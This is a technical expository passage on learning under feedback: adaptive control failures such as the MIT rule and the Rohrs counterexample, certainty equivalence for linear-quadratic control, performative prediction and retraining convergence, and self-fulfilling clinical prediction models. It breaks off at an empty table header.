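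den Boer and Zwart proved that certainty-equivalent pricing may never find the best price. Their remedy forbids prices too close to the average of past prices, within an interval that slowly shrinks. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) cite a consulting firm's report that many industries set prices without experimenting. They calculated the least revenue that any pricing policy must lose over T periods through not knowing the demand line. It is of order √T in general, but only log T if the seller already knows average demand at one price.

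*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) proves that some loss is unavoidable, using candidate demand curves that all cross at one price, which is also the best price for one of them. Sales at that price can't distinguish the curves, so a seller has to charge less profitable prices to learn which is correct. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) reports incomplete learning in a numerical example where an electricity company sets prices by certainty equivalence.

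Whether a controller needs to experiment can depend on which quantity is unknown. If a seller already knows how strongly demand responds to price and has to learn only its overall level, the chosen price doesn't interfere with learning. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) explains that certainty-equivalent pricing, which sets prices as if the current estimates were correct, then needs no price experiments. The operator of a server pool is in the same position if the capacity per server is known and only traffic is uncertain, but not if the operator must also learn the effect of adding a server.

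Acting more cautiously can make the learning problem worse. Åström considers a system with a known a of 1 and an estimate of b whose variance is P. The action that minimises the expected squared state one step ahead is

u = −b·x/(b² + P),

with the estimate in place of b. For an estimate of 0.2 with a variance of 0.16, this gives u = −x, whereas certainty equivalence gives u = −5x. But if the variance is 4, the cautious controller applies only u = −0.05x. Such small actions produce almost no evidence about b, so the variance barely falls and the controller stays timid.

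### Failures in adaptive control

Adaptive controllers adjust their settings while they run. Engineers used them in aircraft before they had a theory of them, and Åström lists the November 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane among the disasters of that period. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) reviews methods whose defects were not immediately apparent and usually showed up as unexpected instability. He thinks practitioners are right to distrust the technology, and argues that restoring confidence requires explanations and remedies.

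One of these methods is the MIT rule, which adjusts a controller's settings to make a system's output follow that of a reference model. It changes each setting in proportion to the current error multiplied by an estimate of how the error depends on that setting. According to Kosut's *Iterative Adaptive Control* (2001), the weakness of such schemes is that designers have to approximate the true dependence, because it involves the unknown system.

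The rule can fail even when the only unknown is a single gain. Let the output obey y″ + y′ + y = θv, where v is a constant command and θ is the adjustable gain, and let the reference model be the same equation with θ = 1. The MIT rule changes θ at a rate of −g × (error) × (reference output), where g is the speed of adaptation. Once the reference output has settled at v, small errors evolve according to the roots of

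s³ + s² + s + g·v² = 0,

and they die away only if g·v² is less than 1. With g = 0.5, the controller works for a command of 1 and becomes unstable for a command of 1.5, although the system is the same in both cases. The output takes time to respond to a change in the gain, so a fast rule keeps correcting an error that earlier corrections were already removing. A larger command multiplies every correction.

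Slower adaptation helps. Dividing the correction by one plus the squared reference output also helps, and makes the loop stable for every constant command when g is at most 1. A more thorough remedy is to derive the rule from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can't increase while the controller runs. Åström shows one for a first-order system, built from the squared tracking error and the squared errors in the settings. The resulting rule guarantees that the tracking error goes to zero, though the settings may not reach their true values.

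That gap allows bursting, in which a controller works well for a long time, suddenly oscillates violently, and then recovers. When the loop is quiet, the data contain too little variation to determine all the estimates, so noise makes some of them drift. In the earlier example, a controller that applies u = −x can't distinguish between pairs in which a and b are equal, and any such pair gives the correct action. At a = b = 1, an error of 0.04 in a changes the action only to u = −1.04x. But if the pair has drifted to a = b = 0.02, the same error changes it to u = −3x, and the state starts doubling. The large swings provide the missing variation, the estimates improve, and the loop becomes quiet again.

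Persistent excitation prevents the drift. Designers can also pause estimation when the data are uninformative, keep the estimates within limits, or pull them gently towards values known to be safe. In the example, a lower limit of 0.5 on b would keep a small error in a from producing a dangerous controller.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that adaptive controllers with proofs of stability could fail because of fast dynamics that the proofs ignored. Engineers describe such dynamics with a transfer function, which gives a system's response to signals of different frequencies. The designer of the controller assumes that the plant is

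2/(s + 1),

a system that responds to a change with a time constant of one second. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor acts about fifteen times as fast as the assumed plant, so it hardly affects slow signals. The controller is meant to make the measured output y respond to a command r as the reference model 3/(s + 3) would. It applies u = k₁r − k₂y and adjusts both gains continuously. For the assumed plant, the correct gains are k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1, and no positive value of k₂ makes the loop unstable. The real loop becomes unstable when k₂ exceeds about 17, and at that limit it oscillates at about 16.1 radians a second.

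Each of these inputs destabilised the simulated loop:

- a constant command of 4.3
- a command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t)
- a constant command of 2, with a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) added to the output

As in the MIT rule, the large constant command fails because the effective speed of adaptation grows with the square of the command. The oscillating command fails because the real plant's output lags its input by more than the assumed plant's ever would. The assumed plant's lag never exceeds 90 degrees, so the update moves the gains in the right direction. At 16.1 radians a second, the real plant lags by 180 degrees, and the update moves the gains in the wrong direction.

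In the last case, the controller tracks its command well for a long time before it fails. A constant command gives evidence about only one combination of the gains, since every pair with k₁ = k₂ + 0.5 follows it perfectly. The rule raises k₂ in proportion to the error multiplied by the output. The disturbance appears in both, so their product is positive on average, and k₂ rises slowly until the loop becomes unstable.

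Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It did undermine stability proofs that assumed the designer knew the plant's order. Åström lists the assumptions of one such proof, which Graham Goodwin and co-authors published in 1980. The designer must know the plant's delay, the sign of its response, and upper limits on its complexity, and the plant must not show certain initial responses in the wrong direction. Rohrs's actual plant is third-order, which exceeds the first-order limit his designer assumed.

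The remedies keep adaptation within the range where the simple model is accurate. An engineer can supply enough variation at low frequencies, filter fast signals out of the updates, and stop adapting when the error is no larger than the known disturbances. An upper limit on k₂, such as 5, would also have stopped the slow drift well before k₂ reached 17. Adaptive controllers have worked in industry under suitable conditions. Åström's colleagues in Lund connected a self-tuning regulator by telephone to an ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna, and the regulator raised the crusher's power from 170 to 200 kW.

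### Limits on controller change

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the controller fixed while they collect data. They then fit a model, redesign the controller, run it, and repeat. Kosut shows that this cycle has its own difficulty, because each model describes the system as it behaved under the previous controller. Anderson similarly points out that a fitted model is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a redesign based on it may make the system unstable.

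Rohrs's plant illustrates this. With k₂ = 1, the loop responds slowly, and the model 2/(s + 1) fits the data almost perfectly. An engineer who wants a loop about fourteen times as fast would calculate from that model that k₂ should be 20, but the real loop is unstable when k₂ is above 17. If the engineer tries k₂ = 5 first, the real output oscillates at about 10 radians a second before it settles. The simple model predicts no oscillation, so the engineer discovers the neglected dynamics while the loop is still stable.

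Kosut and Brian Anderson proposed such gradual tightening after discussing how people learn to windsurf, starting with gentle corrections and making faster ones as they gain experience. In their windsurfing approach, the engineer starts with a slow loop and makes it a little faster after each round of identification. This reduces the risk of instability but doesn't guarantee the best final controller. Even with unlimited data in every round, the cycle can settle only on a model that best fits the data its own controller produces. Kosut points out that another model would generally score better once its own effect on the data is counted.

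Data collected under the current rule can help show how far the rule can safely be changed. In the earlier example, the engineer doesn't know a or b, but can measure that u = −0.5x multiplies the state by 0.5. Changing the rule to u = −(0.5 + h)x makes the multiplier 0.5 − bh. If the engineer knows only that b is positive and at most 2, the loop is certain to remain stable when h is between −0.25 and 0.75. The move to u = −x (h = 0.5) is within this range, but the destructive move to u = −3x (h = 2.5) is far outside it. After a change within the range, the engineer can also measure the new multiplier and use both measurements to calculate a and b.

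Glenn Vinnicombe proved a general version of such a limit for linear systems in the 1990s. The new controller will also stabilise the plant if its distance from the old one, measured by how differently the two behave in a loop, is smaller than the stability margin of the present loop. The engineer has to estimate that margin from closed-loop data, so a poor estimate weakens the guarantee.

Kosut adds a test that can rule out a controller before anyone runs it. The engineer checks whether data already recorded are inconsistent with the performance the new controller is supposed to achieve, and discards the controller if they are. A controller that passes may still perform badly, because the data may contain too little information about it.

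Anderson also discusses multiple-model control, in which the designer prepares several models and a controller for each. A supervisor switches to the controller whose model has best predicted recent data. It can choose badly when the models make the same predictions under the current controller. For example, data from u = −0.5x would not distinguish a model with a = b = 1 from one with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The supervisor might switch to u = −3x, and the data would show which model was right only as the state began to grow.

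### When small model errors cost little

Certainty equivalence performs very well for one important class of problems. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied linear systems in which the controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost. With one state x and one action u, the cost could be x² + 0.01u², which penalises both large errors and large actions. They proved that, for small enough ε, if every estimated coefficient matrix is within ε of the true one, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε².

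The proof first shows that a small error in the model causes a proportional error in the controller's gain. The cost curve is flat at the best gain, so a small error in the gain raises the cost in proportion to the square of that error. With the true values a = b = 1 and the cost just given, the best action is about −0.99x. The table shows what happens when the engineer overestimates a and underestimates b by the same amount.

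| Error in a and in b | Action chosen | Increase in long-run cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.01x | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | −1.09x | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | −1.21x | 5% |
| 0.2 | −1.48x | 31% |
| 0.3 | −1.82x | 214% |
| 0.35 | −2.03x | no upper limit |

For small errors, the only case the theorem covers, doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost. As the error approaches 0.35, the cost rises much faster, and beyond about that point the controller destabilises the system.

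The main result also requires a linear system with independent Gaussian noise, and actions that can move the state wherever the controller needs it. The engineer must know the cost function, which must penalise every component of the state and of the action. The main result assumes that the controller observes the whole state, but Mania and colleagues prove a similar one for noisy, partial observations. They also explain that no single limit on ε works for all systems. If b is tiny, an estimate of zero has a tiny error but describes a system that no controller can affect.

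Certainty equivalence works for much larger model errors than the theorem guarantees. For a = b = 1 and a cost of x² + u², the theorem's bound applies only to errors below about 0.0003, even if its unspecified constant is as small as 1. Direct calculation shows that errors of 0.1 in both coefficients raise the cost by only 2.7%. Mania and colleagues say they chose a simple formula over the tightest possible one.

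Mania and colleagues compare their result for certainty equivalence with one for a robust controller, which allows for a range of possible models instead of trusting one. The guaranteed upper limit on the robust controller's extra cost is proportional to ε, so this controller is less efficient than certainty equivalence when errors are very small. But it remains stable for larger errors, and they conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate. With N observations, the error in fitted coefficients typically falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the extra cost of certainty equivalence falls in proportion to 1/N, while the limit for the robust controller falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

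This favourable result is consistent with the failures because it assumes a model that is already accurate. The log collected under u = −0.5x isn't enough to identify such a model. The pair a = 0.6, b = 0.2 fits a million observations as well as the true pair does, despite errors of 0.4 and 0.8. Minimising the cost x² + 0.01u² with this pair gives u ≈ −2.43x, which destabilises the real system. Whether the errors cause harm also depends on the cost function. The cost x² + u² penalises actions so heavily that the same pair gives only u ≈ −0.17x, and the real system remains stable.

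In the Rohrs counterexample, no first-order model is accurate at the frequency where instability begins. The theorem gives the long-run cost of a fixed controller, but the MIT rule and bursting involve settings that change while the system runs. When Mania and colleagues extend their analysis to a controller that keeps learning, the controller adds random variation to its actions.

More data reduce the risk of a bad estimate but do not remove it. *Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (2023) points out that, with Gaussian noise, a controller calculated from least-squares estimates may be destabilising however much data the engineer has collected, so standard guarantees hold only with a chosen probability below 1. *On Instability of LS-based Self-tuning Systems with Bounded Disturbances* (2019) finds a similar risk for self-tuning regulators, which can stabilise linear systems when there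 is no noise but may make them unstable when there is any noise, however small.

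## When repeated retraining settles and when it diverges

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that even when people react to a forecast, a correct one exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. An operator still has to find that correct forecast, usually by retraining the model on the outcomes that followed earlier forecasts.

In the server pool, retraining never reaches the correct load forecast of about 73.5%. Suppose requests arrive at a constant 900 per second, and the operator always forecasts the previous hour's load. A forecast of 90% produces a load of 60%, and a forecast of 60% produces a load of 90%, so the forecasts alternate between the two for as long as the operator keeps retraining.

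Several forecasts can also be correct at once. Suppose a lender forecasts the default rate of a group of borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is 30% or less, 10% of the group default. If it is 70% or more, 90% default. In between, the default rate rises two percentage points for each point the forecast rises. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each be correct. A lender that starts at 45% and retrains on the observed rates will forecast 40%, 30% and then 10%, while one that starts at 55% will forecast 60%, 70% and then 90%.

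If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, as the load did when the controller rounded up to whole servers, there may be no correct forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the framework of that name, gives an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if the forecast is lower. Engineers would create this pattern if they prevented an outage whenever its predicted probability was 50% or more and otherwise let it happen. Retraining from a forecast of 0 then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

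Perdomo's 2025 paper removes the need for continuity by requiring only that forecasts be right on average over many occasions. In the outage example, an operator could choose at random between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%. Outages would then occur about half the time, matching the average forecast, even though each forecast would determine whether an outage happened. Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the 2025 result relies on online multicalibration, a method that keeps adjusting forecasts until they match average outcomes within many overlapping groups of cases. The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that forecasts don't affect the features, which are the inputs the predictor uses.

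### The retraining recursion

In Hardt's model with feedback strength β, a deployed forecast f leads to an average outcome of s + βf. The fixed part s could be how long visitors would watch a video if the platform did nothing to promote it. The forecast with the lowest average squared error equals the average outcome, so retraining gives

f(t+1) = s + βf(t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Here the stable forecast is s/(1 − β). Subtracting this value from both sides of the recursion shows that each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the current forecast and the stable one by β. A forecast that starts at any other value therefore converges to the stable one only if β is between −1 and 1.

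If s is 2 minutes of watch time and β is 0.8, retraining from a first forecast of 0 gives 2, 3.6 and 4.88 minutes, and the forecasts approach 10. If s is 1 and β is −1.5, the stable forecast is 0.4, but retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625. Each forecast is 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the one before, and on the opposite side. A real quantity such as server load can't swing without limit, so a linear model of it must eventually become inaccurate. The server pool is on the boundary between settling and diverging, because β is exactly −1 at its correct load forecast.

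The sign of β isn't always obvious in advance. Police patrols sent where a model predicts crime may deter it, which makes β negative, or record more of it, which makes β positive.

Feedback also changes the effect of a lasting error. Suppose the system is at its stable forecast when a fault starts adding e to every newly fitted forecast. The forecast is too high by e after one round, by e + βe after two, and by e + βe + β²e after three. If β is between 0 and 1, this sum grows to

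e/(1 − β),

so β = 0.8 multiplies the error by five. In the video example, a fault that adds 1 minute raises the forecast from 10 minutes to 15 and the actual watch time from 10 to 14. An engineer who compares each forecast with the outcome that follows never sees an error of more than 1 minute. If β is between −1 and 0, feedback reduces the error instead. At β = −0.5, the lasting error is two-thirds of e.

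*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) argues that a system retrained on records shaped by its own actions can drift further from the truth with every cycle. In one example, a shop restocks early because a model predicts a shortage. The shortage doesn't happen, sales stay flat, and a model retrained on those sales may treat demand as naturally stable. In the recursion, this drift levels off at e/(1 − β) when β is between 0 and 1, and grows without limit only when β is 1 or more. The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how strong the feedback usually is.

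Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the options by s, but not the values themselves. If β is 0.8 for every video, each stable forecast is five times the video's own s, so the ranking is correct. But the ranking can change when feedback differs between options, a case Hardt also analyses. A video with s = 2 and β = 0.8 has a stable forecast of 10, while a better one with s = 4 and β = 0.5 has a stable forecast of 8.

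The recursion still holds if deployment changes which kinds of videos and visitors appear in the data, as long as every kind still appears and the predictor can fit each one separately. It also holds for yes-or-no outcomes if forecasts affect the log-odds linearly and the operator retrains with logistic loss. Both cases assume enough data to measure each average exactly.

### Penalties and other ways to damp the loop

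An operator can make retraining converge by penalising large predictions. In Hardt's version, the predictor minimises the average of (f − y)² + δf², where y is the outcome and δ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f(t+1) = (s + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

Each round now multiplies the distance from the resting point by β/(1 + δ), so the forecasts converge whenever 1 + δ is larger than |β|. But the penalty δ also biases the forecasts, which settle at s/(1 + δ − β) instead of s/(1 − β). At that point, the outcome is 1 + δ times the forecast. For example, with s = 1 and β = −1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 moves the resting point from 0.4 to about 0.29, where the outcome is about 0.57, twice the forecast.

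This example also converges without bias if the operator moves each forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome, or fits it to all the outcomes recorded so far. The table compares the methods, each starting from a forecast of 0.

| Retraining method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the latest outcome | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | none |
| Fit the latest outcome with penalty δ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
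| Move halfway to the latest outcome | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Fit all outcomes so far | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.4 |

Halfway moves also work in the server pool. Starting from 90%, the operator would forecast 75% and then 73.5%, which comes true.

Slow reactions can have the same effect as partial updates. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way towards their new distribution after each deployment. If the data move halfway and the operator retrains every round, the forecasts follow the third row of the table. Waiting for people to react fully before retraining removes this effect, and the forecasts follow the first row.

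When feedback is positive, retraining on all past data approaches the stable forecast much more slowly than retraining on only the latest outcomes. At β = 0.8, fitting only the latest outcomes removes 90% of the initial distance from the stable forecast in 11 rounds. Fitting all outcomes so far takes about 47,000 rounds if every round contributes the same amount of data, because outcomes influenced by the early forecasts stay in the average.

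Hardt finds a similar slowdown for language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier versions of the model. If each new training set is 10% real text and 90% output from the latest version, the model's distance from the distribution of real text shrinks by 10% a round. If the developers instead keep all earlier text and add the same amount each round, 10% of it real, the distance falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Each halving of the distance then multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about 1,000.

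Partial updates and accumulated data don't help if β is above 1, because any forecast above the stable one then produces an outcome higher than the forecast. A penalty can make the forecasts settle, but below the outcome. With s = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 1, they settle at 2 while the outcome is 4. If only the ranking matters, the operator can instead rescale all the forecasts to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that if β is positive and the same for every option, the pattern of forecasts across options then approaches the pattern of s, unless it starts as the exact opposite. When 90% of the influence on clicks comes from the display ranking and 10% from quality, the tangent of half the angle between the two patterns shrinks by at least 10% a round.

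An operator can also estimate β from successive changes in the forecast, then calculate the stable forecast directly. In the second row of the table, the forecast rises from 0 by 0.5 and then falls by 0.375. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives β = −1.5. This estimate is accurate only if s stays constant. If s rises from 1 to 1.1 between the two rounds, the same calculation gives −1.3.

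The calculated forecast isn't always useful either. For s = 1 and β = 1.5 it is −2, which is stable only in the sense that retraining from exactly −2 returns −2. Any error, however small, would grow by half each round. If several options all have β = 1.5, ranking them by their calculated forecasts also reverses their order by s.

### A convergence theorem

Most predictors have many parameters instead of a single forecast. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the list of parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when the operator deploys a model with those parameters. Each retraining chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous model.

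- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards. With one parameter, moving it by d changes the slope of the loss by at least γd.
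- The smoothness L is an upper limit on changes in the slope. Moving either the parameters or a data point by d changes the slope by at most Ld.

If ε is less than γ/L, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Call the models that retraining makes from them the first and second retrained models, and let d′ be the distance between them. For simplicity, suppose there is one parameter and the best values lie inside its permitted range. On the first model's data, the average loss has zero slope at the first retrained model. Strong convexity implies that, on the same data, the slope at the second retrained model is at least γd′ in size. But on the second model's data, the slope at the second retrained model is zero. The two sets of data are at most εd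 apart, so switching between them changes the slope by at most Lεd. Therefore γd′ is at most Lεd, or

d′ ≤ (εL/γ) × d.

If εL/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ, so all starting points lead to the same model. With a factor of 0.8, the distance from that stable model falls by 99% within 21 rounds. For a single forecast with squared loss, γ and L are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of β, so the condition is that β lies between −1 and 1, as in the recursion.

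Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one example, the loss is y × θ, where θ can range from −1 to 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ starts at 0.5, y is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next round sets θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between the two. This happens however small ε is, because a loss that is a straight line in θ is lowest at one end of the range, and a tiny change in the data can switch which end that is. The model at θ = 0 is stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

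The basic theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee halves the upper limit on ε, and the amount of data required grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the distance to the stable model takes about 2,048 (2¹¹) times as much data per round.

One simulation of loan applications tested retraining on data from a credit-scoring competition, covering 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated bank fits a logistic regression to ten features. Applicants can change three of them: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. Each applicant shifts each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. This is the applicant's best response if shifting a feature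 by *a* reduces their utility by *a*²/(2ε). The shifts don't change who defaults.

In experiments by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. With only two features, a large ε made the models oscillate. γ/L was at most about 0.03 in these experiments, and 0.01 was the only tested value of ε that met the condition ε < γ/L.

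They also tested a method that takes one small step towards a better model each round instead of refitting it completely. None of those runs met the theorem's condition for convergence, but the ones with small ε still converged. The condition can therefore be much stricter than a particular system requires. For a single forecast with squared loss, sufficiently small steps converge for every β below 1, including −1.5, while the theorem for this method covers only values between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulation uses real financial records but assumes how applicants respond, so a bank can't use it to find its own ε.

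### Stability by choosing among models at random

The theorem doesn't cover strong feedback or outcomes that jump. Jumps are common because many organisations act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. In such cases, a single stable model may not exist. They also cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and co-authors showing that when εL/γ is above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, even if the response is continuous. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for every problem in that class.

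Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the operator choose among several models at random. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Their method uses no-regret algorithms from online learning, where a model changes after each new data point. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

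A uniform mixture of a no-regret algorithm's first T models is provably stable to within the average regret, however the data respond to the models. No-regret guarantees hold for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing each model, so they also hold when each model influences the data that follow it. The only remaining difference, between the observed data points and the distributions they came from, is zero on average.

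Fitting a model to all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. In the outage example, fitting only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An operator who starts at 0 and fits all past outcomes instead forecasts 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. The forecasts approach 0.5, and outages occur about half the time. After T rounds, the shortfall from stability is roughly proportional to (log T)/T. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the operator can use gradient descent, which takes a small step against the slope of the latest loss. The shortfall is then proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

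The result also holds when several organisations deploy predictors that affect each other's data, as navigation apps do when they direct drivers onto the same roads. An earlier theorem for this setting required the sum of the predictors' squared εL/γ values to be below 1. If each value is 0.4, six predictors meet the condition but seven do not. Farina and Perdomo do not need this condition, as long as every organisation uses a no-regret algorithm. They prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

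Farina and Perdomo say their result helps explain why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops, but their proof assumes bounded losses, and the algorithms they discuss keep the parameters within a bounded range. Suppose s = 1 and β = 1.5, and the operator caps forecasts at 10. Retraining raises the forecast to 10, where the outcome is 16. The best permitted forecast for an outcome of 16 is still 10, so the model is stable by their definition, even though only the cap stopped the feedback.

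### When the policy changes the dynamics

A controller can also change the rule by which the system moves from one state to the next. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) gives the examples of a well-known investor whose strategy changes how others trade, and an autonomous car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

A simple example shows why this is riskier than forecasting. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), the controller applies u = −kx, and people's reactions to the controller make a = 1 − 1.5k. After each round, the engineer measures a and sets k equal to it, which would bring the state to zero in one step if a stayed the same. Starting from k = 0, the successive gains are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, as in the divergent forecasting example. But with k = 1, a falls to −0.5 and each step multiplies the state by −1.5,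 so after ten steps the state is more than 50 times its original size. The system becomes unstable while the engineer is still collecting data for the next refit.

Cai and colleagues study systems with many state variables over a fixed number of steps. They write the dynamics at each step as a fixed matrix plus a random perturbation whose distribution depends on the policy. The controller combines a fixed feedback rule with learned responses to recent disturbances. A policy is performatively stable if, under the dynamics it causes, no other policy has a lower expected cost.

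The condition for a unique stable policy resembles the theorem for predictors, but each time step t has its own sensitivity εₜ. Cai and colleagues multiply each εₜ by weights for all the later steps and require the sum to be less than a number that measures how sharply the expected cost curves upwards. The weights are larger when the state can become larger. Early sensitivities count the most because a change in the dynamics at the first step can affect every later state.

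If the dynamics are always stable, the condition holds when the sum of the sensitivities is small. If they are always unstable, the early sensitivities must be exponentially smaller than the late ones. For a system that grows by at least 10% a step over 60 steps, the formula's limit on sensitivity is about 3,000 times lower for the first step than for the last.

Cai and colleagues tested this with a simulated investor who trades 10 stocks over 60 days. They used the same set of sensitivities in increasing, decreasing and random order. Learning converged for all three orders when the dynamics were stable, and also when they could be stable at some steps and unstable at others. When the dynamics were unstable, it converged only for the increasing order.

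Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so neither a violation of it nor a run that diverges proves that no stable policy exists. Their conclusion that large early sensitivities rule out a stable policy therefore does not follow. Their learning algorithm also receives the full dynamics matrix at every step, whereas most engineers would have to estimate it from data collected under feedback, which several models can fit equally well. In their model, the policy changes how much the dynamics vary, but not their average.

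### Stable models, accurate models and good outcomes

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining doesn't look for this model, because it compares candidates only on data from the model already in use. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of 1/2 + θX for heads, and the true probability is

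1/2 + μX + εθX.

Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and deploying it makes the true probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable value is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal value, which gives the lowest loss after deployment, is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.333. When X is 1, the stable model correctly forecasts a 75% probability of heads, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model forecasts 83.3% when the true probability is 76.7%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833.

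The less accurate probability has the lower loss because it makes the coin more predictable. A correct forecast p of a yes-or-no event still has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which falls as p moves away from 1/2. Moving the true probability from 75% to 76.7% reduces this error by 0.0086, while the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability adds only 0.0044. Rewarding a predictor for low loss after deployment therefore also rewards it for steering outcomes.

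When feedback is weak, the choice between a stable model and an optimal one hardly matters. In the coin example with ε = 0.02, the stable θ is 0.204 and the optimal θ is 0.208. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex and changes at a limited rate as the data change, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to ε/γ.

Stronger feedback can make the stable model the worst available. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier papers found such cases. It happens in the coin example when μ = 0, ε = 0.8 and forecasts can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Retraining converges to a forecast of 50%, which matches the actual chance of heads but has an average squared error of 0.25, higher than that of any other forecast. A forecast of 100% makes heads come up 90% of the time, so its average squared error is only 0.1. A forecast of 0% has the same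 error because it makes heads come up 10% of the time.

Even a model that is both stable and optimal can lead to a bad outcome. For the lender whose interest rates affect defaults, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct, and retraining would leave either unchanged. Both have an average squared error of 0.09, the lowest any forecast can achieve in this example, but nine times as many borrowers default under the second. To prefer the first, the lender has to include defaults in its objective as well as prediction error.

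## Why high accuracy after deployment can hide harm

Hospitals often adopt a predictive model because it was accurate on past patients, then monitor it by checking that it stays accurate. A model can pass that check because its use is harming people.

Suppose a hospital treats every patient in two groups, A and B. Six months later, 50% of group A and 70% of group B are alive. Without treatment, only 20% of group A would survive. Researchers fit a model to these records, and it correctly forecasts survival rates of 50% for A and 70% for B. Because the treatment has severe side effects, the hospital then reserves it for patients with good prospects, meaning a forecast above 60%. Group A loses its treatment, and its survival rate falls to 20%. The gap between the groups widens from 20 percentage points to 50.

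The wider gap makes the model look better. The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation has 1. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 after deployment, while the number of survivors falls from 120 to 90.

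*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a realistic version of this case. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients, so it treats only those with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

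### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes than before deployment, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting, where treatment and outcome each have two possible values and the model uses one feature that splits patients into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

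In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's. Whether the movement is good depends on what the model predicts and on the earlier policy.

| Patients treated under the model | Policy before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
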